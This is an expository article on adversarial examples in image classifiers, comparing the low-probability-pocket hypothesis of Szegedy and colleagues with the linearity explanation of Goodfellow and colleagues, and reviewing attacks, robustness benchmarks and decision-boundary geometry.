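# Low-probability regions or linear behaviour: two early explanations of adversarial examples and the defences they suggest

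## Adversarial examples and how they are measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model mislabels it, although its true class has not changed. Most of the research concerns images. A classifier that recognises a photograph correctly can assign it to an unrelated class after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they altered a series of photographs so that a leading image network of the time labelled them "ostrich".

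Researchers have disagreed about the cause of adversarial examples almost from the start. The 2013 paper offered one explanation, and a year later *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered another, although Ian Goodfellow and Christian Szegedy had worked on both papers. The two explanations suggest different defences, and judging them requires some terminology and a way to measure how easily an attacker can fool a model.

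### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three, for red, green and blue, usually scaled from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). The classifier is a function that turns this list into one score per class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

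Three collections of images recur in this field:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits in grey, with 784 pixels per image and 60,000 images for training.
- CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with 32 × 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 values per image.
- ImageNet holds larger photographs in 1,000 classes, which networks often take in at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

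The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For example, a probability of 0.9 yields a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 yields 4.6. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss over many labelled images. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image to increase the loss. To do this, the attacker uses the input gradient, which lists, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients for training, computes it quickly. The size of the input gradient is the slope of the loss at that image.

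Each possible image corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes, and an adversarial example lies just across that boundary from the image it came from. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with two groups of points on a plane. A straight line separates the groups without error, but it cuts through some of the small squares that mark the permitted changes around each point. A boundary that avoids all the squares has to be much more complicated.

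A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each with 256 brightness levels, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images, a number about 7,400 digits long. Nearly all of them look like television static rather than photographs. The training and test images both come from the data distribution, which is the probability distribution that natural images follow. Accuracy on a test set therefore measures performance on new draws from this distribution, and gives very little information about points that the distribution almost never produces.

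Many researchers also assume that natural images lie near a low-dimensional set inside the full space, called the data manifold. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate its dimension at about 20 for the images of a single class, in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They calculate this from the distances between each image and its two nearest neighbours. This method gives estimates that are too low when samples are scarce, so 20 is better read as a rough lower bound. Even several times that number would be tiny compared with the full space, which has 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 150,528 for ImageNet.

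### Norms and perturbation budgets

To make "slightly altered" precise, researchers measure the size of the change, δ, which is a list with one entry per pixel value. A rule for measuring this size is called a norm, and the literature mostly uses two. The L∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

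The L∞ and L2 norms of the same change can differ a great deal. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image shifts by 8/255, which is eight brightness levels on the 0 to 255 scale that image files use, the L∞ norm of the change is 8/255, or about 0.031. Its L2 norm is 8/255 multiplied by the square root of 3,072, or about 1.74. If only one value changes, by 0.5, both norms equal 0.5. This second change is about sixteen times larger than the first in L∞ but less than a third as large in L2.

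The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that a test allows, measured in a stated norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for defended models, adopted the budgets that most later work uses: 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. Each CIFAR-10 budget allows some changes that the other excludes. The uniform shift by 8/255 is exactly at the L∞ limit but more than three times the L2 limit, while the single large change is within the L2 limit but exceeds the L∞ limit.

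The argument for the L∞ norm starts from the precision of the data. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that an image with 8 bits per pixel discards any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier's prediction should not change when every value moves by less than that. The limits used in experiments are larger and vary with the kind of image. On MNIST, where each pixel is effectively either ink or blank paper, people can still read the digit after every pixel shifts by 0.25 of the brightness range, and Mądry and colleagues used a limit of 0.3. The limit has to stay below 0.5, because an attacker who can move each value that far can turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier could then label them all correctly.

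A budget is meant to guarantee that the true label stays the same, but it doesn't cover every change that preserves the label. An image of a cat can still show a cat after a rotation or colour shift that changes its pixel values far beyond any of these limits. Croce and colleagues therefore treat resistance to small L∞ or L2 changes as necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier.

### One-step and many-step attacks

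To find an adversarial example, an attacker looks for the change within the budget that raises the loss most. There is no formula for this change in a deep network, so the attacker searches for it using the input gradient.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. It computes the gradient once at the original image x and moves every pixel value by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

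x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input. The method would find the worst permitted change if the loss were linear across the whole perturbation budget. Where the loss curves, the gradient at x can point in the wrong direction by the end of the step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step carries the image outside the budget, the attack moves it back to the nearest permitted point. In L∞, this means clipping each value to within ε of its original value. In L2, the attack follows the gradient itself rather than its sign. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of two brightness levels within a budget of eight, and started from a random point near the image. An attacker can also restart the search from several random points and keep the best result, since the search may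 get stuck from some starting points but not others.

### Robust accuracy and why it is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is ideally the share it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it impractical for large ones. Researchers instead run several attacks and report the share of images on which every attack failed.

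Robust accuracy measured by running an attack can be too high but never too low. A successful attack produces a misclassified image within the budget, which proves that the model is not robust on that test image. If the attack fails, a better search might still succeed, so the measured figure may overstate robustness. For example, if an attack breaks 450 out of 1,000 test images, the true robust accuracy is at most 55%, and it could be far lower. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no permitted change can succeed on a given image, but this bound is often well below the true value.

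The same network's measured accuracy can drop substantially when an attack searches more effectively for adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist attacks, and its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts. Their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

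Running an attack for more steps does not help if the model's gradients are useless. In gradient masking, the gradients mislead attacks even though adversarial examples remain nearby. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) lists this among the reasons why robustness claims can be misleading. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give an example that can arise unintentionally. If a network's scores are very large, the softmax can give the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. They found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem, and ordinary PGD had little success against it. Dividing all its scores by a constant restored the gradients without changing any prediction, and gave a much more accurate measurement of its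 robustness.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to catch such cases without manual tuning. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises cross-entropy.
2. The same algorithm with a different loss, which depends on ratios between score differences, so that multiplying all scores by a constant has no effect.
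3. An attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and only queries the model with altered images.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences. It works best on models with usable gradients and no randomness, and the RobustBench leaderboard, which uses it as the standard test, excludes defences that lack these properties. Those defences need an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy measured under any attack.

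A model's accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, as the RobustBench leaderboard illustrates. In April 2026 the first CIFAR-10 entry had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% in L∞. The second entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the same kind of trained network and scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. Another attack, which used a substitute gradient for part of the computation, reduced this to 73.10%, turning an apparent gain of a point and a half over the underlying network into a small loss. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model because its comparison uses the leaderboard's AutoAttack column.

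Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, raise two further problems with a single AutoAttack score. First, we can't tell from the score how far it is above the true value, so a strong defence and a weak attack can produce the same number. Their alternative pools many attacks that seek the smallest successful change for each image, and it matched or improved on AutoAttack's estimate in L2 on 12 of 13 models held back for testing. Like AutoAttack's score, the distances it finds are upper bounds, since every attack in the pool may have missed a smaller change. Second, the score measures robust accuracy at only one budget, ε. Robust accuracy falls as ε grows, and which of two models is more robust can depend on the ε chosen. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences they ranked, 17 moved by at least five places in L2 as the budget varied.

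These cautions matter most for defended models, because the upper bound on robust accuracy for ordinary undefended networks is so low that it hardly needs tightening. Bunzel reports that 98 defended CIFAR-10 models average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% L∞ robust accuracy, while the best undefended model reaches 99.5% on clean images. For ImageNet, the averages are 73.12% and 46.69%, and the best undefended model reaches 91.0% on clean images.

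### The puzzle

Salvatore and colleagues tested an undefended CIFAR-10 network that classified 94.78% of clean test images correctly. Its robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was 0%, meaning that for every image the network classified correctly, AutoAttack found a misclassified image within that budget. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had already constructed a nearby misclassified image for every image they tried on every network they studied.

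The two percentages are hard to reconcile. The network had not seen the test images before, so its success on them shows that it learned something that generalises beyond its training set, and one would expect it to classify images that look identical to them correctly too. The test set contains thousands of images but few that the network misclassifies, which suggests that such inputs are rare, yet one lies next to almost every image.

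Szegedy and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples form pockets of extremely low probability in input space. In their account, natural images almost never fall into these pockets, but the pockets are scattered so densely that nearly every image has one close by. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, so thousands of tiny changes, each in the direction that raises the loss, add up to a large change in the output.

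## The first hypothesis: low-probability pockets in input space

The pocket hypothesis came out of an experiment in which Szegedy and colleagues searched for the closest misclassified image to a given one. Their search has no fixed budget, unlike the later FGSM and PGD attacks described above, and the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. For an image x and a chosen label l, the task is to

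minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here r is the change to the image, ‖r‖ is its L2 norm, f gives the predicted class and m is the number of pixel values. The last condition ensures that the result is still a valid image.

The condition f(x + r) = l is awkward for an optimiser, because the predicted class jumps from one label to another and gives no hint of which way to move. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty and minimised

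c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

with the pixels still kept in range. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to l, and the constant c sets the price of a larger change. They varied c to find the smallest change that still produced the label l. For each value of c they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients and keeps each variable within fixed limits. The procedure finds the true minimum if the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips to get stuck in. A deep network's loss is not convex, so the distances found for deep networks are only upper bounds.

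The paper reports these distances as an average distortion per pixel, which is the L2 norm of the change divided by √m. On AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, the distortion averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or less than two brightness levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The distortion was larger for the MNIST networks, but about 0.06 was enough to reduce their accuracy to 0%. For comparison, Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the digits, a distortion about sixteen times larger. People could hardly read the results, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right.

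### Three claims in one hypothesis

Szegedy and colleagues state the hypothesis in two short passages. One describes adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that are "hard to efficiently find by simply randomly sampling the input around a given example". The other, in the paper's closing discussion, suggests that the set of adversarial examples has extremely low probability yet is "dense (much like the rational numbers)". These passages contain three separate claims:

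- The rarity claim is that random noise around an image almost never produces an adversarial example.
- The scatter claim is that adversarial examples form tiny separate pockets spread through the whole input space.
- The density claim is that adversarial examples lie where the data distribution puts very little probability.

Confusingly, the original uses the word "dense" in the scatter claim. In mathematics, a set is dense if every neighbourhood of every point, however small, contains a member of the set. The density claim is instead about probability density, or how often natural images occur in a given part of the space.

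Only the rarity claim, of the three claims, had direct experimental support in the paper, from the noise comparison. Szegedy and colleagues presented the rest as a possible explanation and said they did not understand how often adversarial examples occur. More than a decade later, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, still found no consensus on the mechanism.

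### A classifier that fails on the rational numbers

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) turns the comparison with rational numbers into an actual classifier. The classifier's task is to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It gives the right answer for every irrational number and the wrong answer for every rational number, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers.

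This classifier has no measurable error on randomly drawn numbers. The rationals can be listed one after another, so we can cover the first with an interval of length η/2, the second with one of length η/4, the third with one of length η/8, and so on. The intervals have a total length of at most η, which can be as small as we like, so the rationals have zero total length. A number drawn from any smooth distribution, such as a bell curve, is therefore irrational with probability one, and the classifier labels it correctly.

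Yet there is an error arbitrarily close to every input. The classifier correctly labels √2 = 1.41421356… positive, but it labels 1.4142 negative, although the two differ by less than 0.00002. Longer truncations of √2 give errors that are closer still. The classifier's accuracy on natural inputs is therefore 100%, while its robust accuracy is 0% at every perturbation budget, however small. As in the puzzle this example models, random noise does no harm, because √2 plus a random draw from a bell curve is again irrational with probability one.

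Tanay and Griffin objected that nothing explains why training would produce such a rule. The classifier above works because somebody designed it to treat rational numbers differently. A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce the average loss on its training images, and Szegedy and colleagues did not identify a step in that process that would create tiny pockets of error around every image.

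The analogy also cannot be exact. A standard network computes its scores as a continuous function of the input, so if the correct class scores highest at x by some margin, it also scores highest throughout a small ball around x. That ball contains no adversarial examples, whereas every interval contains rationals. By the same argument, if the wrong class scores highest at an adversarial example, it does so throughout a small ball, which has positive volume, unlike the set of rationals. For a network, the scatter claim can mean at most that the pockets are very small and that nearly every image has one within a short distance.

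### None of the claims implies another

Adversarial examples would be just as hard to hit by chance if they lay beyond a flat decision boundary close to the image, rather than in pockets. Tanay and Griffin noted this in defence of their own view that the boundary lies close to the data. The MNIST figures allow a rough calculation. A distortion of 0.06 per pixel over 784 pixels is an L2 distance of 0.06 × 28, or about 1.7. Suppose that a single flat boundary lies that far from a digit and everything beyond it is misclassified. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 per pixel moves the image about the same distance, but in a random direction. Only the movement perpendicular to the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is 0.06. To cross the boundary, this movement would have to be 28 standard deviations from its mean, which in practice never happens.

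Even noise with a standard deviation of 1, which moves the image about 28 units, would push it across this boundary less than 5% of the time. The real network made far more errors under such noise, which is expected because there are nine wrong classes and the distances to the boundary vary. So the noise experiment supports the rarity claim but gives no reason to prefer scattered pockets over one large region of errors. If natural images never occur beyond the flat boundary, the density claim is also true here, even though the scatter claim is false.

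The classifier on the real numbers shows that mistakes can be rare and scattered without all lying in low-density regions. Suppose that the numbers come from a bell curve centred on 3. The rational numbers, which the classifier gets wrong, have total probability zero, so it still scores perfectly. But they occur near 3, where data are most common, as well as far out in the tails. A low error rate limits the total probability of the mistakes but doesn't show that each one lies in a sparsely populated region. A filter that rejected inputs from such regions would accept a rational number close to 3.

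Error regions can be scattered without being rare. A classifier could be correct near the data manifold while small, separate error regions fill a third of the rest of the space. Natural images would never fall into these regions, but random noise that moved an image off the manifold would land in one about a third of the time.

Researchers have also accepted one of the claims while rejecting another. Goodfellow and colleagues dismissed the idea that pockets of adversarial examples fill space as the rationals do, but still described the networks' errors as occurring at points with low probability under the data distribution. By contrast, *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) described the hypothesis as one about a dense set and separately discussed work that found adversarial examples in high-density regions.

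### Linear classifiers in the same experiment

The 2013 paper contains evidence against the scatter claim as a general explanation. As well as deep MNIST networks, Szegedy and colleagues attacked linear softmax classifiers, which have no hidden layers and compute each class's score as a weighted sum of the pixels. The most accurate of these had an average minimum distortion of 0.062, compared with 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units.

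A linear softmax classifier cannot have pockets. It predicts "3" wherever the score for 3 exceeds the nine other scores, and each of these nine comparisons divides the input space with a flat boundary. The inputs labelled "3" are those on the 3 side of all nine boundaries, so they form a single connected region with flat sides. With ten digits, there are at most ten such regions. Adversarial examples for this classifier were still about as close to the digits as those for the deep network.

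The loss of a linear softmax classifier is convex, so the search should find the true minimum distortion for the chosen label, while the deep network's 0.058 is only an upper bound. Stronger weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, raised the linear models' distortion to 0.10 and 0.14, although the second of these models misclassified a fifth of the ordinary test digits. Similar distances also do not prove a shared cause. Tanay and Griffin argue that linear classifiers and deep networks fail in different ways. Still, the linear results show that a classifier can be this fragile on MNIST without any pockets, so distortions of this size in a deep network are not evidence of pockets.

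### The Lipschitz bounds

The paper's one mathematical analysis of instability concerns how much a network can magnify a small change. A function φ has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖

for every input x and every change r. It is the steepest slope of the function anywhere. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first upper bound on this constant for a neural network.

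The bound for the whole network is the product of the bounds for its layers, because if one layer can magnify a change by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together can magnify it by at most L₁ × L₂. The bound for a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. The usual activation functions, such as the ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), never magnify a change. For AlexNet, the bounds ranged from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth, and the product of all eight is about 790,000.

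A small product L would prove that a network has no adversarial examples within a certain distance. If the correct class leads by a margin M, no change shorter than M/(√2·L) can alter the prediction, because the difference between two scores changes by at most √2·L times the length of the change. This guarantee is almost useless for AlexNet, because with a margin of 10 and pixels scaled from 0 to 1, it covers changes only up to a length of about 0.00001, while the perturbations that fooled the network had an average length of about 2.5.

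A large product proves nothing, as Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged, because the actual Lipschitz constant may be much smaller. The bound assumes that each layer stretches a change as much as possible and passes it on in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux showed that the bound is exact only when the layers line up in this way. In an idealised case with randomly oriented layers, each of which stretches one direction far more than the rest, the bound is too large by a factor of about π for every activation layer, or about 100 for a network with five linear layers. They also proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even with two layers. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) finds the plain product to be the loosest of several published upper bounds.

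Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the gap on AlexNet's convolutional layers, using squared lengths. Their bound, which is generally tighter than the product, was about a thousand times larger than the greatest local magnification they found numerically. The ratio of output variation to input variation across ImageNet images was a thousand times smaller still. The directions that the network magnifies most are therefore very unlike the ordinary differences between photographs.

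Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who presented the paper to a reading group in 2014, found the Lipschitz argument unpersuasive for another reason. The constant describes the whole input space, as Shalizi (2014) observes in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"*, but adversarial examples depend on how the network behaves near particular images. A function can have a huge Lipschitz constant because of one steep spot far from any image.

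Even knowing the exact Lipschitz constant would not establish whether adversarial examples are scattered in pockets. A linear classifier with large weights, for example, has a steep slope everywhere and no pockets. The analysis is about how strongly a network can respond to small changes, so it is closer to the linearity explanation than to the comparison with rational numbers a few paragraphs later.

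### Did the paper blame extreme nonlinearity?

Later writers often describe the first hypothesis as the view that deep networks are too nonlinear. The 2013 paper offers limited support for this. Szegedy and colleagues call a network's output a highly nonlinear function of its input, and in their abstract they attribute "counter-intuitive properties" to the networks' expressiveness, the wide range of functions that networks can represent. They also call the learned mappings "fairly discontinuous" in the abstract, which they can only mean loosely, since a finite Lipschitz bound rules out a literal discontinuity. But they don't mention nonlinearity as the cause in either of the passages where they state the hypothesis.

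The stronger version appeared a year later, when Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that "speculative explanations" had attributed adversarial examples to extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with too little model averaging and regularisation. They cited nobody for this. Tanay and Griffin later attributed the explanation to the 2013 paper, saying that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that high nonlinearity made the pockets possible. This is a reasonable inference, because only a nonlinear classifier can have pockets, but it is still an inference, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2013 paper's own results for linear classifiers.

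Later papers also changed other details. Two surveys, *Adversarial Examples* (2018) and *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), place the pockets in the data manifold, whereas the original passage refers to the manifold "represented by the network". Natural images lie on the data manifold, so placing the pockets there is hard to reconcile with the density claim. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes the rational numbers as "not dense", which is false and reverses the point of the analogy. The original passage used the rationals because they come arbitrarily close to every number while having zero total length.

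## Are adversarial examples isolated points or broad regions?

The noise experiments of 2013 support the claim that adversarial examples are rare, but they cannot distinguish scattered pockets of error from one large error region behind a flat boundary. To find out whether the errors were scattered, researchers had to examine the shape of the error regions.

### How often noise crosses a flat boundary

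A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If a classifier's error region is a half-space that begins at distance d from an image, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel causes an error with probability

Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(−t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies more than t standard deviations below the mean.

For the MNIST networks of 2013, d is 1.68, so the boundary is 28 standard deviations away for noise with σ = 0.06. The formula gives a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷² that such noise crosses it. More generally, if the boundary is flat, the rarity claim follows from the number of pixel values, n, alone, because noise as long as the adversarial change has to move the image √n standard deviations towards the boundary to cross it. This is 55 standard deviations for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet.

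The formula works less well for stronger noise. At σ = 0.3 the boundary is 5.6 standard deviations away, and the predicted error rate is about 10⁻⁸. Szegedy and colleagues measured error rates of 5% and 4.3% on two networks with sigmoid units. Both networks classified all of these training images correctly without noise, so the noise caused all of the errors.

The nine wrong classes can't explain this gap, since nine flat boundaries at the same distance would multiply the probability by nine at most. One likely cause is that 1.68 is an average, and the error probability rises so steeply near the boundary that a minority of close images can dominate the total. An image at a distance of 0.3 crosses the boundary 16% of the time, so if three images in ten were that close, they would produce nearly all of the observed errors. The other likely cause is that the boundary may curve, since noise with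 σ = 0.3 moves a digit about 8.4 units, five times the distance to the boundary. The published averages are not enough to tell the two causes apart. Either way, tiny pockets would explain an error rate below that of a half-space, and the networks' rate was above it.

### Classifiers that withstand noise but not attacks

The same pattern appears in larger networks. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a version of the flat-boundary result for perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the image. If the boundary is at distance ε, the probability that one such perturbation changes the label is at most

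½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

If the decision boundary is flat, a random perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image, up to twice as long as the adversarial change, causes an error with probability about 10⁻¹⁹². Such errors are also rare when the boundary is curved, as long as it is a moderate deformation of a plane.

Sutton and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into two-class problems and trained a small convolutional network on each. The median test accuracy was 95.8%, and a gradient-based attack succeeded on 90% of the test images. For each vulnerable image, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the length of the smallest successful attack they had found. When the radius was twice that length, at least one of the 2,000 perturbations changed the label for only 0.17% of the vulnerable images. The figure was 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. On ImageNet, random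 perturbations at ten times the length succeeded on 2.5% of the vulnerable images for one pre-trained network and 1.4% for another.

The 41% is far above the theoretical prediction. For a CIFAR-10 image at ten times the attack length, the bound is about 10⁻⁷ per draw, so 2,000 draws should succeed on at most 0.02% of images. A weak attack could explain much of this difference, because it overestimates the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were only 60% of the distance the attack found, a flat boundary would produce at least one success in 2,000 draws on more than half of the images.

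Sutton and colleagues also constructed an example that shows why random noise misses the errors. Two classes fill the two halves of a high-dimensional ball, with a gap between the flat faces and the classifier's boundary midway between them. Nearly all the points in a high-dimensional half-ball lie close to its flat face, so nearly all of them are vulnerable to a small attack. With a gap of fixed width, the probability that random noise changes a label falls exponentially as the dimension grows, whereas without the gap it stays roughly constant. The boundary is flat in both cases, so the width of the gap determines whether noise reveals the errors.

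### Following one direction, then adding noise

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples are scattered by checking inputs along a single line. They used a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. They took an MNIST image of a "4" and added ε times the sign of the loss gradient, for a range of positive and negative values of ε. As ε varied, the ten class scores followed nearly straight lines with occasional kinks. The network was correct only near ε = 0, and the wrong predictions filled long unbroken ranges of ε. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples occur in contiguous regions, "not in fine pockets".

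If a classifier failed only on a set like the rational numbers, it would switch between right and wrong endlessly along such a line. The sweep rules this out for the line tested. It does not show how wide the error region is in other directions, because a long thin tube of errors would produce the same plot. The largest values of ε also make the digit unrecognisable, so only part of each range contains adversarial examples in the strict sense.

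Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested the other directions by adding random noise to adversarial examples. They used a linear logistic classifier and a convolutional network on MNIST, and the OverFeat network on ImageNet. For each model, they made 125 adversarial images with the same kind of search as in the 2013 paper. They created 100 noisy copies of each adversarial image and of its original at each of several noise levels. The noise variance ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial change.

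Tabacof and Valle concluded that adversarial images are not isolated points, because removing all the adversarial labels took noise considerably stronger than the original adversarial change, especially on ImageNet. If the images were isolated, a little noise would have restored the correct label or produced a third one. The regions around the original images were still much more stable than those around the adversarial images.

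A flat boundary would explain both the difference between datasets and why the original images are more stable. The search stops just after crossing the boundary, while the original image is the full distance away on the other side. If an adversarial image lies past a flat boundary by 1% of that distance, noise of the same length as the adversarial change would push it back across 39% of the time on MNIST, but less than 0.01% of the time on OverFeat, which has 146,523 input values. Results from the linear classifier support this explanation. Its boundaries are flat, yet small amounts of noise returned more of its adversarial images to the correct class than they did for the convolutional network.

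One result fits a flat boundary less well. With noise of the same variance as the adversarial change, nearly every adversarial image for OverFeat either kept its label in all 100 noisy copies or lost it in all 100. If a point lies beyond a single flat boundary, noise centred on that point can cross back over the boundary at most half the time. The images that always changed label must therefore have had boundaries on several sides or a strongly curved one, so some of the error regions seem to be narrow around the point the attack found.

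### Predicting the distance from the error rate

The flat-boundary formula also works in reverse. If we know how often noise causes an error for one image, we can calculate how far away a flat boundary would have to be. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, write this as

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where μ is the error rate under noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23. The noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image would be about 5.5 units away, more than twenty times farther.

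For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that caused exactly 1% errors, and used PGD to search for the nearest misclassified image. They did this for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including some trained on noisy images and one trained adversarially. Most test images were close to the line the formula predicts. This experiment avoids the averaging problem in the MNIST calculation because it compares the distance and error rate of the same image. The agreement suggests that differences between images account for much of the gap in the 2013 figures, although the experiment used different datasets and networks.

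They also plotted two-dimensional slices through an image, a noisy copy that the network misclassified, and an adversarial example found by PGD. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle boundary at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found an image labelled as a poodle at 0.189. In the slice, the errors from noise and from the attack belonged to one connected region with a nearly straight edge. However, when the attack could target any wrong class, it found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024, so a slice aimed at one class can miss a much closer error.

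Ford and colleagues' strongest evidence against scattered pockets comes from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which applies to sets of any shape. Suppose that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ around an image causes errors at a rate μ below one half. Then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, and the median distance reaches this limit only if the errors form a half-space. Splitting the half-space into many small pockets with the same total probability would bring errors closer to a typical noisy copy. Ford and colleagues used PGD on five networks and found median distances close to the limit, so the errors appear to be arranged almost as compactly as possible. However, PGD can overestimate these distances, and pockets too small for it to find would not affect the measurement.

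Because of the link between noise and attacks, testing a network under noise is also an easy way to check a defence. Several published ImageNet defences that relied on gradient masking did no better under Gaussian noise than an ordinary network, so their developers could have spotted the problem with this test. But the link does not hold for every network. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resisted small changes without becoming more accurate under noise, because its boundaries are far from flat.

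### Fifty directions at once

A slice covers two dimensions out of thousands. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how many independent directions lead from an image to a nearby boundary. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that made the network misclassify it, then repeatedly searched for the smallest such change orthogonal to all the previous ones, until they had 50 directions.

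The search kept every perturbed image within the valid pixel range. An earlier method by Tramèr and colleagues instead clipped the pixel values afterwards, which alters the directions. Paiton and colleagues checked that method on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of its directions was still exactly orthogonal.

The table shows how many of the 100 CIFAR-10 images had a boundary within a given L2 distance along the first, second, fifth and tenth directions. The counts are calculated from the accuracies Paiton and colleagues report for an ordinary network and for one trained adversarially with a budget of 0.5.

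| Network and distance | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, within 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| Ordinary, within 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Ordinary, within 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarially trained, within 0.5 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Adversarially trained, within 1 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| Adversarially trained, within 2 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

For the ordinary network, all 100 images had at least ten orthogonal adversarial directions within the standard L2 budget of 0.5, and 89 had ten within half that budget. The distance rose most over the first few directions, then slowly up to the fiftieth. The changes to the ordinary network's images were still hard to see after 50 directions, while those for the adversarially trained network became noticeable at about the twentieth.

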